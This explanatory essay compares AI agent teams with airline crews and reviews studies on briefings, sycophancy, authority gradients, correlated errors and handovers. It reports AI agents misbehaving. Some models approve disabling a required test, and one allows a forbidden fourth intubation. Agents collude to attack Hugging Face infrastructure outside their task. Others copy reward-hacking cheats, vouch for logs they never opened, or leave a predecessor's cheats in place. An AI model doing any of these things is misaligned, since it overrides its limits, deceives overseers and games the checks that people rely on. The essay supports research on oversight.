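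A senior title may achieve much less than a specific duty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference, and the games were bad either way. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports that other evidence on whether agents work better under a manager is contradictory.

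### Briefing: what should teammates know beforehand?

The safety document worked as a written briefing. It helped about as much whether or not the agents tested the finished software, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own modules.

People who work with an AI teammate need to know what it does well and where it fails. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of teaching them this. Sixty people, most of them regular video gamers, played a surveillance game in which they flew one aircraft and an AI teammate flew another. Twenty read a six-page "model card" describing how the teammate made decisions and its strengths and weaknesses. Another twenty flew a practice round with it, and the rest did neither.

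Both kinds of preparation helped people find a sensible division of work sooner. They sent the AI's aircraft to inspect enemy weapons, because it could take more damage, and looked for targets themselves. But average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 with the card, 1,295 with the practice round and 1,275 with neither. People who had read the card tended to leave all the risk to the AI, which prevented both very low and very high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with practice, but did not test this.

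The teammate in that game followed fixed rules that could be described well in six pages. A language model is much harder to describe, because the same model can have the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on another.

A briefing can also bring out facts that only one member knows. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong answer, while facts held by individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups running on its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running on other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. One possible remedy is for each member to begin by stating what only it knows. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* similarly proposes training hospital clinicians to ask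 an AI system for information it might otherwise never mention.

### Challenge: when the model defers

Language models can defer too, agreeing with the person they are working for even when that person is wrong. This tendency is called sycophancy. Suppose a model suggests that a breathless patient may have a clot in the lung, and the doctor replies, "It's only a panic attack, isn't it?" A sycophantic model would agree and stop raising the possibility of a clot. Training models to give answers that people rate highly encourages this behavior.

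*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 AI models respond to a difficult teammate whose lines were scripted. Some of the tests are based on accident reports. In one set, which resembles the Portland hold, a senior teammate becomes absorbed in a minor problem as the main deadline approaches. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic redirected the team in time in 67 to 94 per cent of these tests. They passed at least 93 per cent of the tests in which a single teammate pressed them to take an unsafe shortcut.

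The models did worse at holding a position. In negotiation tests, a teammate pushed for a worse deal and threatened to walk out. Across all 19 models, 1,031 runs failed because the model gave in, and in 86 per cent of those it had objected at least once. The stakes were low, since the leading models' deals still achieved 95 per cent of the best possible joint result. But first officers in cockpits may also raise a concern once and then drop it.

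Pressure from a group made some models less safe. Claude Opus 5.5 approved a request to switch off a required software test in 22 per cent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43 to 48 per cent when four or more backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates it approved only 8 per cent, so team size did not cause the increase. Three of the other leading models never approved the request.

In a simulated hospital case that closely resembles Elaine Bromiley's, three attempts to insert a breathing tube had failed, and the protocol forbade a fourth. One model, GLM-5.3, allowed another attempt in 19 per cent of runs when one teammate asked for it, and in 42 per cent when fifteen more agreed.

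Deference among agents has also caused trouble outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, although they had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wu and colleagues quote METR, which evaluates AI systems, as partly blaming "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

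AI agents can also form an authority gradient. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents handling a clinical case in sequence, with the third giving a biased recommendation. The final answers were always right when the later agents had no information about the third agent's standing, but always wrong when the instructions stressed its experience, even though those instructions included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

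An agent in the captain's position has the opposite duty, to listen well. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents decide whether a scientific conference should accept a paper. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review supported it. The agents sided with the vague majority 48 per cent of the time. They sometimes made the same decision after reading only the paper, but adding the reviews raised the rate by about 17 percentage points. Reminding the agents of their duty to weigh the arguments cut the rate from 48 to 28 per cent, but also made them slightly less likely to follow a majority whose reviews were detailed.

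The same agents did much better when they could look up the answer. When they acted as judges and the case record contradicted a lawyer's false statement, they repeated the statement in only 2.9 per cent of rulings.

### Challenge: when the person has to decide

A model that flags a problem helps only if the person responds well. In experiments, doctors have followed models that were wrong and benefited too little from models that were right.

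*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases more accurately when they saw a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did not improve. Biased answers from the model greatly reduced the benefit.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the harm from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment does not show how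 often wrong advice misleads radiologists in a clinic.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A wider meta-analysis, cited by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, found that people working with AI did not, on average, do better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger.

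The models in these experiments mainly gave advice. Objecting after a doctor has decided is closer to a first officer challenging a captain, and doctors might resist it more.

*The AI Colleague* proposes that hospital staff apply the two-challenge rule from TeamSTEPPS to AI suggestions as well as to colleagues' plans. A hospital could also apply the rule to the model's own warnings, so that if nobody answered one, the model would repeat it and then alert a second doctor. But people can learn to ignore frequent warnings, a problem that Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) discuss in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*. A trial would need to count ignored warnings and false alarms as well as the errors caught.

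### Cross-checking: how much does a second checker add?

The value of a second checker depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10). But if the second checker misses four-fifths of the errors the first missed, together they miss 8 per cent (0.10 × 0.80).

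Suppose a first checker misses 100 out of 1,000 errors. An independent second checker with the same 10 per cent miss rate would catch 90 of those 100, but one with similar blind spots might catch only 20, leaving 80 undetected. Testing the second checker alone would not reveal the problem, because it could miss those 80 and only 20 of the 900 that the first one caught, which is still 10 per cent overall. A third checker that also missed four-fifths of the remaining errors would lower the joint miss rate only from 8 to 6.4 per cent.

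The four-fifths figure is hypothetical, but language models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Copies of one model can also behave very similarly. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name.

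A second copy of the same model is therefore probably a weak check on the first. A different company's model is probably better, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to err in the same places. A check that does not rely on a language model's judgement, such as running the code or examining the patient, is more likely to catch errors the models miss.

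Agents that see one another's work can also learn to cheat from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

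Cheating spread even when the reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. They may have concluded that the team tolerated cheating, or the record may have shown them how to pass a test that honest code could not.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When the record showed one cheater and nobody's work was labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

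Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

That model had a different weakness when Wu and colleagues asked it to check a team's test logs, one of which a teammate had altered to hide misconduct. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model, Fable 5.1, never gave a false all-clear with up to four teammates. With sixteen, in 74 per cent of runs, they opened only some of the logs, missed the misconduct and still vouched for every log. Two OpenAI models opened all sixteen logs every time. A supervisor should therefore ask which logs an agent opened as well as what it concluded.

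### Debriefing: what carries over to the next job?

After a flight, a captain can ask what went wrong, and the crew will remember the answer. An AI agent usually starts a new session with only the information somebody has saved for it, so a debriefing with an agent has to produce a written record or a change to the system.

Vaid's experiments suggest that what is passed to the next agent affects whether it cheats. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting with a fresh agent removed most of the increase in cheating, though it could presumably lose useful lessons too.

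Wu and colleagues studied agents that inherited unfinished work from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record. The five leading models handled 81 per cent of these takeovers correctly, compared with 97 per cent when they did the same tasks from the start. Sometimes a model pointed out the cheat and then left it in place.

In a small follow-up, the new agent also received a list of its predecessor's changes. The list helped it see them but often did not lead it to fix the problems. Edited test files remained in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, but code written to fool a test remained in 16 of 24 instead of 22.

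These are tests of handovers. To test debriefing, researchers could ask mixed teams to review a job together, record which warnings people or agents had ignored, and then do a similar job. They could compare these teams with teams that had skipped the review.

### Where the comparison with a crew fails

An AI agent has no career to fear, so it lacks one of the main reasons that junior pilots keep quiet, but it may still fail to speak up. Agents gave way to groups and to teammates described as experienced. They also often fail to notice what needs doing. In Wu and colleagues' tests, models had noticed the need in only 12 per cent of the cases where they failed to take the initiative. Teaching an agent firmer phrases would not help in the other 88 per cent.

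Because AI agents have no career, they also lack one restraint on false reporting. A pilot who signs for a check that never happened can lose their licence, but agents have, in Anthropic's words, "no reputation to lose".

Using copies of one model makes an AI team riskier because every copy has the same faults, though a developer can correct all the copies at once. Copying also makes AI teams easier to study, because researchers can put thousands of agents through the same situation, which no airline could do with its crews.

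Results from one kind of human-AI team may not transfer well to another, such as from one person using an assistant to a group working with several agents. Hughes and Habli (*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, 2026) sorted the teams in 53 papers into five types that differed in how members depended on one another, communicated and shared leadership.

Finally, an agent can do the work of a safety lead but cannot be held responsible for it, because it cannot lose a licence, compensate a family or answer to a court. Gao and colleagues argue that people should keep the final say over goals and critical decisions, however capable the agents become. But a doctor who has five minutes to approve the work of sixteen agents may be accountable for work they cannot check.
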